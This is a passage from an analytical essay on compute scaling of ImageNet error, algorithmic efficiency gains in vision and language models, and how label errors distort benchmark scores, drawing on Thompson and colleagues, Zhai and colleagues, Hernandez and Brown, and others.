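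In the 2022 data, error still falls slowly with compute under several checks. A line fitted to the most efficient tenth of models gives an exponent of 11.9, and allowing for a yearly improvement in algorithms raises it to 15.5. Estimates for other benchmarks are less stable. For object detection, which requires a model to locate objects as well as name them, the exponent was around 50 in the 2020 version and 16 in the 2022 version. An exponent of 50 would mean that halving the error takes a quadrillion times the compute, a result that reflects the data more than object detection itself.

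Another reason these exponents may be too high is that the compute figures are rough. The regression treats all the scatter around the line as differences in error between models with the same compute, but mistakes in the compute figures also add scatter, and they make the fitted line flatter and the exponent higher. Predicting compute from error instead would multiply each exponent by the share of variation explained. The 2022 figure would drop from about 12 to a little under 9, or roughly 400 times the compute per halving of error, and the 2020 figure would drop from 9 to about 4, the theoretical minimum. The best value is probably somewhere between the results of the two regressions, since some of the scatter comes from good and bad designs and some from poor records.

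### The price of 5% error

Thompson and colleagues then extended their lines to error rates nobody had reached. In the 2020 version, they start from NoisyStudent, whose error they put at 11.5%, and project that reaching 5% would take $10^5$ times as much computing and cost about $100 billion on the hardware of the day.

That projection appears to rest on the regression with only 13 models. Cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% divides it by 2.3, and $2.3^{14}$ is about 116,000, which matches the published factor. With the exponent of 9 from the larger set of models, the factor would be about 1,800. NoisyStudent itself cost around $1 million according to the 2020 version, so reaching 5% would then cost about $2 billion.

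The two versions also project costs from a second curve, which fits the data about as well. On this curve, compute grows exponentially with performance, so each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount to 1/error (0.87 in the 2020 version). Cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% raises 1/error from 8.7 to 20, which takes 13 tenfold increases in compute.

| | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
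| Starting error | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Compute for 5% error, power law | $10^{28}$ FLOP | $10^{26}$ FLOP |
| Cost, power law | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Compute for 5% error, exponential | $10^{36}$ FLOP | $10^{30}$ FLOP |
| Cost, exponential | $10^{19}$ dollars | $100 trillion |

The lower 2022 figure on the exponential curve is about what the whole world produces in a year. The 2020 figure is about 100,000 times higher. For a 1% error, the 2022 version projects $10^{33}$ FLOP with the power law and $10^{92}$ with the exponential curve.

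The power-law estimate of the computing needed to reach 5% error fell by a factor of about a hundred between the two versions. One reason is that CoCa had already brought the error down to 9.0%. Another is that the exponent is lower. In the 2022 version, going from 9.0% to 5% takes 567 times as much computing, which corresponds to an exponent of about 10.8.

A third curve in the 2022 version gives a much lower estimate. On this curve, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by 3.3 percentage points, so getting from 9% to 5% would take only about 16 times the compute. The trend can't hold for long, because the error would reach zero at about 500 times the compute. Still, the curve explains 62% of the variation, compared with 71% for the power law, so all three curves fit the existing data reasonably well. But their estimates of the compute needed to reach the next target differ by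 a factor of tens of thousands.

Thompson and colleagues present these numbers as a measure of how much more efficient hardware and algorithms would have to become. They didn't expect anyone to spend such sums.

### Experiments that change only the scale

Published models differ in compute, design, training images, date and how carefully they were tuned, so a line fitted to them doesn't isolate the effect of compute. The line may also understate the benefit of extra compute, because researchers often publish a small network because it is unusually accurate for its size, perhaps for use on a phone.

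The alternative is to fix the type of network and vary its size and training data. One critic complained in July 2020 that Thompson and colleagues had gathered scattered data points from the literature while ignoring a series of controlled experiments of this kind. The complaint was fair, because the 2020 version of their paper cites none of the main experiments.

A team at Baidu had published one three years earlier. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, trained ResNets on subsets of ImageNet ranging from one image per class to 800. For each subset they looked for the network that did best, trying depths from 10 to 200 layers and sizes from 89,000 to 121 million parameters. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the networks did little better than guess. Beyond that, top-1 error fell as a power law in the number of images $m$:

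$$E \propto m^{-0.309}$$

Halving the error therefore takes $2^{1/0.309}$, or about 9.4, times as many images. The best network's size grew as $m^{0.573}$, so 9.4 times the images needs about 3.6 times the parameters. If the operations per image rise in proportion to the parameters, and the number of passes through the data stays the same, halving the error takes about $9.4 \times 3.6 \approx 34$ times the compute. For top-5 error, which fell faster, the same calculation gives about 9 times the compute.

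This is below the theoretical minimum of 16 for top-5 error, partly because the number of parameters grew much more slowly than the amount of data. The theory of Thompson and colleagues assumes that both grow equally fast.

Hestness and colleagues also compared designs for predicting text and recognising speech. A better design lowered the whole line but left its slope almost unchanged. If images behave the same way, a better design reduces the compute needed for any given error by a fixed factor, but halving the error again still multiplies the compute by as much as before. Hestness and colleagues expected the line to flatten eventually near an error floor, but had seen this only in toy problems.

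### Scaling up and scaling down

In the 2022 version, Thompson and colleagues added a section defending their approach. They argue that an experiment covers only the designs its authors try, whereas a survey of published models also captures new inventions. If so, error should fall faster with compute in the survey than in the experiments. For some families of networks it falls more slowly, which Thompson and colleagues attribute to the way the experiments measure scaling.

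Their explanation is that researchers usually take a good network and make smaller versions of it. If the small versions are especially bad, the line from small to large is steep, and the family seems to benefit greatly from compute. As an extreme case, they imagine a network that becomes useless if its training uses one operation fewer. It would seem to scale very well, but more compute might not improve it at all.

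NASNet, a family of networks designed by automated search, is their main real example. Its compute grows with performance to the power of only 5.3. If that rate continued, a NASNet with as much compute as one of the largest vision models would have an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the record. Nobody had built a NASNet that good, so they infer that the rate doesn't continue. EfficientNet, a family that stays close to the best results at most sizes, has an exponent of 12.3, very close to the 12.2 they find for the field on the same measure.

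The warning about extrapolating from small networks is sound, but the NASNet example doesn't show that controlled experiments are misleading in general. A larger NASNet might perform worse than expected only because it was trained on the same 1.2 million images as a small one. A fairer test would increase the data along with the size of the network, and a team at Google ran one on a much larger scale than Baidu's.

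### A curve that bends

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained networks with five million to two billion parameters on up to three billion images. Their training runs ranged from less than one day on a single TPU core to the equivalent of more than 10,000 such days. For over two orders of magnitude of compute, the best results followed a power law. The largest networks then fell behind it, so they added a constant:

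$$E = aC^{-b} + c$$

Here $c$ is the error floor, and only the part of the error above it follows the power law. (They also made a small correction at the other end, because even a model with no training gets a few answers right.)

If error has a floor, each halving of the total error takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. Suppose that error can't fall below 5%, and that halving the part above 5% always takes 16 times the compute. Then going from 13% to 9% takes 16 times the compute, as does going from 9% to 7% or from 7% to 6%. Someone fitting a simple power law to each step would find exponents of 7.5, 11 and 18, even though the underlying process hadn't changed.

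The networks in Zhai and colleagues' experiment show the same kind of bend. The table below gives their ImageNet error when a simple classifier is trained on each network's output for only ten labelled photographs per class. Each network had processed about 16 billion images, counting repeats, from the collection of three billion. The last column gives the compute needed to halve the error at the rate of improvement between the previous row and the current one.

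| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Error | Compute to halve error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ti/16 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 47.9% | – |
| S/16 | 22 | 9.2 | 32.4% | 10 times |
| B/16 | 86 | 35.1 | 23.2% | 16 times |
| L/16 | 303 | 122.9 | 18.5% | 46 times |
| g/14 | 1,011 | 533.1 | 15.7% | about 490 times |

Within one family of networks, then, the compute needed to halve the error rises from below the figure for Baidu's ResNets to about the 2020 figure for published models. These comparisons enlarge only the network, so they somewhat overstate the compute needed by a team that also trains for longer. Even so, much of the disagreement between experiments and surveys may come from measuring different parts of the same curve. Thompson and colleagues were right that results from small networks are too optimistic. But the rise need not mean that compute is becoming less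 effective, since a floor below which error cannot fall would also produce it.

Running out of data has a similar effect. When the L/16 network trained on 30 million images, training it ten times as long raised its error on the ten-photograph test from 27.8% to 32.8%. With three billion images, the same increase in training lowered the error from 23.2% to 18.5%. The tiny Ti/16 network had an error of about 48% with either collection, so the extra images hardly helped it. These results support part of Piekniewski's complaint, that more compute achieves little without far more data, but they also show that compute still helps when the network and the data grow with it.

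The experiment shows how scale affects vision transformers within the range that Google tested. It can't show what a new design would do, and Zhai and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for larger scales or other kinds of network. A survey of published models includes new designs, but it can't separate their contribution from those of compute and data. The experiment is the better guide to what a laboratory would gain from a larger budget next year, while the survey is more useful over a decade in which designs change, provided that error keeps following its trend and doesn't level off.

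### How the forecasts have fared

ImageNet error didn't reach 5% by 2025, and the best well-supported result is still about 9%. A 2021 *IEEE Spectrum* article had suggested, by extrapolating the gains of the preceding years, that error might fall to 5% by then.

The record-setting networks didn't come near the projected compute either. CoCa used at most $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 1/40,000 of what the 2020 version projected for 5% error and about 1/400 of the 2022 figure. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed the $10^{26}$ FLOP in the 2022 projection, but they produced general-purpose models, and nobody has reported using that much compute to train an ImageNet classifier.

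Error has stayed near 9%, which is consistent with the warning that reaching 5% would be prohibitively expensive. But this is weak evidence for the warning, because error would also have stayed there if the lowest achievable error were close to 9%, or if researchers had lost interest in the benchmark.

Progress since 2020 allows a more direct test of the exponents. With an exponent of 9, cutting error from 11.5% to 9.0% should take $(11.5/9.0)^9 \approx 9$ times as much compute, and with an exponent of 14, about 31 times as much. However, CoCa's compute ceiling is only 3.4 times NoisyStudent's.

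Two other networks, Meta Pseudo Labels and ViT-G/14, can be compared with NoisyStudent in the same way. ViT-G/14, the largest network that Zhai and colleagues trained, reached an error of 9.55%. It performs 965 billion operations to classify an image and about three times as many to train on one, so training on some 20 billion images took about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

| Network | Top-1 error | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to NoisyStudent | Exponent 9 implies | Exponent 14 implies |
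|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Pseudo Labels | 9.8% | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ (ceiling) | 1.7 times | 4 times | 9 times |
| ViT-G/14 | 9.55% | $6 \times 10^{22}$ (operations) | about the same | 5 times | 13 times |
| CoCa | 9.0% | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ (ceiling) | 3.4 times | 9 times | 31 times |

The figure for ViT-G/14 counts operations actually performed, while the figure for NoisyStudent is an upper limit. If NoisyStudent's chips were idle half the time, ViT-G/14 used nearly twice as much compute as NoisyStudent, an increase still well below either prediction.

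All three networks therefore took less computing than the 2020 exponents imply. Better methods probably account for some of the difference. Training on more images also accounts for some of it, at least for ViT-G/14 and CoCa, which used about ten and sixteen times as many images as NoisyStudent.

These results show that a laboratory with a better method or more images can cut error with much less computing than the average. They don't refute the regression, which describes an average with a lot of scatter. In the 2020 data, a model typically misses the fitted line by a factor of about 1.26 in error, almost as much as the entire fall from 11.5% to 9.0%, a factor of 1.28.

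## How much of the progress came from better algorithms?

In the decade after AlexNet, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ImageNet accuracy about every 9 to 16 months, according to three studies with different methods. In one of these studies, algorithms account for about 40% of the gain in accuracy over that decade, roughly the same share as compute. These rates are averages or apply to scores already reached, so they may not hold for a new record.

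### Holding accuracy fixed

Researchers can isolate the effect of better methods by choosing one level of accuracy and tracking how much training compute each new network needs to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) chose 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the score of a standard re-implementation of AlexNet. They trained public versions of later networks and counted the operations each needed to match that score.

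The table shows some of their results. Training on an image takes about three times as many operations as classifying it, so the compute in the fifth column is three times the product of the passes, the operations per image and the 1.28 million training images.

| Year | Network | Passes through the data | Operations per image (billions) | Compute to match AlexNet (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
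| 2012 | AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ | – |
| 2014 | VGG-11 | 12 | 7.98 | $3.7 \times 10^{17}$ | none |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | $6.1 \times 10^{16}$ | 4.3 times |
| 2015 | ResNet-50 | 8 | 3.86 | $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ | 2.2 times |
| 2017 | MobileNet | 11 | 0.57 | $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ | 11 times |
| 2018 | ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | $1.1 \times 10^{16}$ | 25 times |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | $6.0 \times 10^{15}$ | 44 times |

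A 44-fold reduction in compute over seven years means the amount needed halved about every 16 months. At the original pace of Moore's law, with chip efficiency doubling every two years, chips would have improved only 11-fold over the same period. Most of EfficientNet's advantage comes from faster learning, since it needs 4 passes through the data, compared with 90 for AlexNet.

VGG and ResNet, which did well in the ImageNet contest, save little or no compute when matching an old record. The biggest savings come from small networks designed to run on little compute, for instance on phones. Setting a new record and matching an old one with less compute were to some extent different lines of work.

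The 44-fold saving also depends on some arbitrary details. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 passes and gained only 0.3 points in the other 28. If training had stopped at 62, the saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate more smoothly for the newer networks than for AlexNet, and this often raised the measured saving by a factor of two to four. Still, they found nearly the same pace with a harder target. Matching ResNet-50 took a tenth of the compute after four years, a halving every 17 months.

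### Estimates from many networks at once

Thompson and colleagues also estimated the effect of better algorithms by adding the year of publication to their regression. They found that three years of better algorithms lowered error as much as using ten times the compute did, so the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 11 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a more detailed model to 124 ImageNet networks. It treats top-1 accuracy $P$ as the product of two terms, one for compute and one for data:

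$$P = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D), \qquad C = \alpha_1 + 0.159\,(\text{year} - 2012) + 0.154 \ln(\text{compute})$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $D$ has the same form as $C$ but with the number of training images in place of compute. A shortage of either compute or images therefore limits accuracy. A year's progress adds as much to $C$ as multiplying the compute by $e^{0.159/0.154}$, or about 2.8, where the exponent is the ratio of the two coefficients.

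That implies a halving every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the model to random resamplings of their networks, the halving time averaged nine months, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Algorithms improve about tenfold a year at the fast end of this interval and about 1.4-fold at the slow end. The interval includes both of the other estimates, so the three results are broadly consistent.

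Erdil and Besiroglu divided the credit by moving from an old network to a new one, changing the year, the compute and the data one at a time. The gain from each change depends on the order, so they averaged each gain over all six orders.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

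In the model, algorithms account for most of the early gains but less than a third of the later ones. Their share fell because compute and data grew much faster after 2017. The model assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, and the data are too sparse to test that assumption, so the falling share doesn't show that researchers were running out of ideas. Nearly all the estimated algorithmic progress comes from using compute more efficiently. The model's estimate of how much algorithms reduced the need for images is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

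### A 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy tried to find out how much 33 years of research would have helped LeCun's group in 1989. He rebuilt their postcode-reading network, which had 9,760 parameters. The original took three days to train. His laptop trained the new version in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster.

The original images seem to have been lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to the old size of 16 by 16 pixels and drew the same number of them, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. LeCun's group had reported a test error of 5.0%. Karpathy's copy got 4.1%, or 82 wrong digits, and he used that as his starting point. He then added modern methods one after another:

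| Change | Passes | Test error | Wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% | 82 |
| Modern measure of error during training | 23 | 4.38% | 87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters | 23 | 3.59% | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% | 43 |
| Dropout, and a simpler function in each unit | 80 | 1.59% | 32 |

Modern methods removed about 60% of the errors without enlarging the network or adding any new digits. But shifted images and dropout require more passes over the training data, so training took nearly four times as long and would have taken almost 12 days in 1989. The two changes that didn't add passes reduced the number of errors only from 82 to 72.

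More data helped too. Training on 50,000 digits without any of the modern methods lowered the error to 2.74%, and adding those methods lowered it to 1.25%. The larger set also took far more computing. The unmodernised network made 100 passes through it, with about 30 times as many image presentations as in the original run. That would have taken about three months on the 1989 workstation.

After that Karpathy was running out of easy improvements. He tried a tiny vision transformer of about the same size, but it did worse than the old convolutional design. Other inventions, such as the shortcuts in ResNet, mainly stabilize the training of much larger networks, so they were of little use to a network with four layers. He concluded that further gains would need a larger network, and that even if he had known in 1989 everything known in 2022, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer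 to make progress.

This was one person's informal experiment on an easy task, and he judged each change by its test error, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. But it shows what knowledge of later methods can and can't do for a small network, which bears on how far the 44-fold saving can be extended.

### Old scores and new records

Thompson and colleagues caution that their time trend may hold for performance away from the cutting edge but much less for improving on the best results. A laboratory trying to set a record, unlike one trying to match AlexNet, doesn't know that the score is possible or roughly how to get it.

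Hernandez and Brown argue nearly the opposite, that 44-fold may be a serious underestimate. Their count starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the compute that AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods. Matching AlexNet by scaling up the methods of 2011 might have taken an enormous amount of compute, if it was possible at all. They think the biggest algorithmic gains often come just before somebody first reaches a given score.

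In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the target accuracy. The compute needed halves every 7.7 months for 60% top-1 accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84%, and every 0.7 months for 88%. The last figure is an artefact, because old methods could hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute, so almost any newer method seems to reduce the compute needed enormously. It supports Hernandez and Brown's point that easy targets understate the value of new methods, but it is little help in predicting how often such methods will appear.

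Some ways of matching an old score with little compute depend on a larger model that someone has already trained. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, a well-known example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an existing ability, but by itself it doesn't reduce the compute needed to set the next record.

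Finding better algorithms also takes compute, and Thompson and colleagues suggest that their time trend may partly reflect this. For example, EfficientNet's designers used an automated search that trained many candidate networks. Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run, and note that such searches widen the gap between that run's compute and the total compute used in development. Without EfficientNet, the largest saving in their table is 25-fold, from 2018.

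### Gains that grow with scale

All of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. If two methods follow power laws with the same slope, that is true. But suppose the old method's error is $k_1C^{-a}$ and the new one's is $k_2C^{-b}$, with $b$ larger than $a$. To match the new method at compute $C$, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

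$$\left(\frac{k_1}{k_2}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,b/a-1}$$

which grows with $C$. A laboratory with a small budget may hardly notice the improvement, while one with a huge budget saves a great deal.

Hestness and colleagues had found that better designs for text and speech left the slope almost unchanged. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, confirmed this for most innovations in language models but found an important exception. They replaced the newer parts of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference to the compute required. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than an older type of network, but it needed only 7.9 times less, so multiplying published improvements together exaggerates their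 combined effect.

The older network was an LSTM, the standard design for text before the transformer, which reads one word after another. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of sizes, the transformer's error fell faster with compute. Its advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated the two lines to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and combined the result with other estimates:

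- Changing from LSTMs to early transformers saves 352 times the compute.
- Dividing the budget better between a larger network and more text saves another 3.7 times, an advantage that also grows at large scale.
- Everything else in their reckoning saves about 2.6 times.

Multiplied together, the gains are about 3,400-fold, and on a logarithmic scale 88% of that comes from the two changes whose benefits depend on scale. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years. Progress that seems to come from a steady stream of inventions may therefore come largely from two, whose full benefits appeared only as laboratories could afford more compute.

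The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same efficient design. Their efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because the saving over those is a constant factor of two.

The evidence that some gains depend on scale is good, but the factor of 352 is little more than an educated guess because it relies on a long extrapolation. The networks in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stayed below $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the fitted lines have to hold for another five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the estimate. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling transformers, and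 better settings might narrow the gap.

Gundlach and colleagues studied text, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment on ImageNet. Karpathy's tiny vision transformer lost to a 1989 network, but much larger vision transformers have set ImageNet records, which suggests that something similar happens with images.

### How fast are the gains in language models?

Estimates for language models vary even more widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement than this algorithmic progress did. Gundlach and colleagues put the resulting total efficiency gain from algorithms at 22,000-fold, about 6.5 times what they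 can account for.

Ho and colleagues assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. But the laboratories with the best methods often have the most compute too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill, who raised this objection, argues that the true rate of algorithmic progress could be up to nine times slower than Ho and colleagues estimate.

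Other figures seem to agree with theirs, partly by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, a forum post, compares three published rates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that two of these rates are for the cost of training a model and the third is for the cost of running one, so they can't confirm each other.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress in two ways, as the fall in compute needed for a given capability and as the rise in capability at a given level of compute. As a check, it also compares individual models whose compute is within a factor of about 1.4 of a reference level. The results were no more precise, and the paper calls the range of values "very wide".

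The studies of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI collected have error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The essay's guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That guess includes the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, which most of the studies leave out.

Part of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared the training recipes and text collections of 2019 with those of recent years. On what they call a "naive" reading of their small experiment, most of the progress came from collecting and filtering text better. Better data saves compute too, but a laboratory can't count on it to keep improving as fast as researchers come up with new ideas.

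### What better algorithms do to the compute bill

The argument for a slowdown assumes that algorithms won't make up for slower growth in compute. The 2022 regression of Thompson and colleagues allows a rough calculation for ImageNet. With the year included, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the base-10 logarithm of error by 0.065, and each year of better algorithms lowers it by 0.022. Halving the error lowers it by 0.301, which gives these times:

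| Growth in compute | Years to halve error, algorithms improving | Years to halve error, algorithms frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Twofold a year | 7 | 15 |
| None | 14 | never |

Better algorithms matter most when compute grows slowly. If compute only doubled every year, they would cut the wait for the next halving from 15 years to 7. Even so, error would fall at half the pace it would with tenfold growth, which is why Thompson and colleagues don't regard algorithmic progress as a way out. (The calculation ignores the error floor, which would lengthen all of these times.)

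The ImageNet records are some evidence that algorithmic gains reach the frontier. The same regression implies that, without better algorithms, going from NoisyStudent's error to CoCa's would take about 45 times the compute. With two and a half years of algorithmic progress, that falls to between six and seven times. The compute ceiling actually rose by a factor of 3.4. CoCa also trained on far more images, and its result was already known when Thompson and colleagues fitted the regression, so this is a consistency check, not a forecast.

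The middle column of the table is also based on the assumption that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if compute stopped growing. If the gains depend on scale, they would shrink as compute growth slowed, and the true times would be closer to those in the right-hand column. Gundlach and colleagues draw this conclusion for language models, and add that without large training runs researchers might not discover which ideas work at scale. However, Epoch AI observes that language models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. So a compute shortage would probably slow the gains from algorithms without ending them, and these gains would reduce the compute needed for a new record by less than the 44-fold reduction for an old one suggests.

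## Does a flat benchmark curve mean that progress has slowed?

A flat benchmark curve does not necessarily mean that progress has slowed. The best models misclassify hardly any of MNIST's readable, correctly labelled digits, and about one in eight of ImageNet's validation images has a wrong label. On the ImageNet photographs with a valid label, error has kept falling, and faster than the usual score suggests. But faulty labels explain only part of the increase in computing needed for each improvement.

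### The scale of the graph

In January 2017, srconstantin described a levelling-off in ImageNet performance on a graph of percentage accuracy. She suggested that accuracy might follow an S-shaped curve, and that performance on both ImageNet and MNIST might be close to the limits of deep learning. In February she instead plotted the negative logarithm of the error for ImageNet and six other image benchmarks. On that scale, every benchmark except possibly MNIST showed steady gains.

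On a logarithmic scale every halving of the error counts equally. The winning top-5 errors in the ImageNet contest show how much difference this makes:

| Year | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Share of the previous year's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
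| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% |

The largest improvement in percentage points came in 2012, and the improvement in 2015 was only a third as large. But the winner in 2015 removed the largest share of errors. A graph of accuracy therefore shows a slowdown in the years when winners were removing the largest shares of errors. After 2015 both measures shrink, so the choice of scale no longer explains the slowdown.

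The MNIST curve looks flat in percentage points because the record error has fallen by only about 0.3 points since 2003. On a logarithmic scale, the error has kept falling, from 40 wrong digits in 2003 to 21 in 2013 and 17 or fewer for the best later committees, but the gains since 2013 are only a few digits.

The right scale depends on the purpose. Somebody sorting a million photographs cares about the number of mistakes, and the 2012 gain would have prevented 94,000 of them, compared with 31,000 for the 2015 gain. Somebody who needs long runs without a mistake cares about the ratio of error rates, and in 2015 the average run rose from 15 photographs to 28. If error has a floor above zero, the curve will eventually flatten on the logarithmic scale too.

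### Too few digits to separate the records

A test set is a sample, so part of any score is luck. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, use the standard formula for the 95% margin around an error rate $\nu$ measured on $n$ images:

$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\nu(1-\nu)}{n}}$$

If a model makes 20 errors on MNIST's 10,000 test digits, the margin of error is about 9, so it might make anywhere from 11 to 29 errors on another sample of the same size. That range covers the records of 2012 and 2013 and most of the later ones.

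Comparing two models on the same digits is more precise, because both face the same easy and hard cases. Let $n_{12}$ be the number of digits that only the first model gets wrong, and $n_{21}$ the number that only the second gets wrong. The first model is worse, with 95% confidence, if

$$n_{12} - n_{21} \geq 1.7\sqrt{n_{12}+n_{21}}$$

Four extra errors can be enough, as Yadav and Bottou point out, but only if the better model makes no mistakes that the other avoids. The two errors between the 2012 and 2013 records can never be enough. But the fall from 40 errors in 2003 to 21 in 2013 passes the test even if the two systems had no errors in common, because the difference of 19 is well above the required 13.3. The gains up to 2013 were therefore real, but MNIST is too small to detect most of the small improvements since.

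ImageNet doesn't have this problem. With 50,000 validation images and an error rate of 9%, the margin of sampling error is about 0.25 percentage points, a tenth of the improvement from NoisyStudent to CoCa. Chance could explain the 0.1-point difference between CoCa and the later record of 91.1%, but not a plateau lasting years.

### How many labels are wrong?

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used neural networks to find labels that might be wrong. A network estimated the probability that each image belonged to each class. The researchers used these estimates to work out how often images of one class carried the label of another, and flagged the images whose given label seemed least likely compared with the best alternative. Five online workers then examined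 each flagged image, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it.

On MNIST, the workers rejected 15 of 100 flagged labels. For ten of the 15, most workers preferred the network's alternative. The other five digits either matched neither suggestion or produced no majority. A model that read every digit perfectly would therefore still be marked wrong on 10 to 15 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 21 for the 2013 record. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes what the best models still miss as "a few pathological test instances". The committee that made only nine errors in 2020 must have agreed with at least six of the rejected labels, which is another reason to distrust its score.

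On ImageNet, the workers rejected 2,916 of the 5,440 flagged labels, which is 5.8% of all the validation images. This was an undercount, because experts who spent 67 seconds on each image instead of the workers' five also found fault with 16% of the labels in a sample that the network had not flagged. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true figure was closer to 20%. More than half of the images in that 20% have a correct label that isn't the only correct one. Without them, about 9% of the labels are wrong, based on the experts' figures.

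In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had already tried to collect every valid label for each photograph. They took suggestions from six models, chosen because together they proposed 97% of the labels that experts had found on a trial set. They kept the official label where all six models agreed with it. For the remaining 24,889 photographs, five raters judged whether each suggested object was present. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs, while the other 3,163 had no acceptable label. A model's first guess counts as right if it matches any of a photograph's accepted labels.

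The most thorough audit is also the most recent. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to label all 50,000 photographs from scratch. The annotators worked on groups of related classes, rewrote misleading class names and drew a box around each object that a viewer notices at once. They found that:

- about 12% of the official labels are wrong;
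- 3.8% of the photographs, included in that 12%, show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes;
- 33.3% of the photographs show objects from more than one class.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, covered 625 of the classes and reported that about 5% of images had no valid class. Some corrections required research. For example, the annotators traced a picture of a snake labeled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and found that it was a sidewinder, a nearly identical species.

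These annotators can be wrong too. They were not animal experts, and they could see models' suggestions as they worked. When they reconsidered difficult photographs that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had labeled differently, they accepted or added its label about half the time. The 12% figure also depends on class definitions that the annotators revised after studying the validation images, while the models had learned the classes from the training images.

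Some inconsistencies in ImageNet's labels can be found without judging what a picture shows. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found that 797 validation photographs also appear in the training set, pixel for pixel, each with a different label. The contest's organisers had apparently removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. A three-billion-parameter vision transformer matched the official label on only 42.5% of these photographs, although its answer was acceptable for 93.4% of those with a full set of labels. The duplicates accounted for nearly a tenth of its errors under the official score.

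### What do the best models score on corrected labels?

Corrected scores for the best models range from about 91% to nearly 99%, depending on who did the correcting and how:

| Audit | Model | Official accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Images in the corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | NoisyStudent | 88.4% | 90.6% | 46,837 |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Three-billion-parameter vision transformer | 89.5% | 97.9% | subset of about 20,000 |
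| Vasudevan and colleagues | Greedy Soups | 90.9% | 98.6% | subset of about 20,000 |
| Volkov and colleagues | EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 48,114 |

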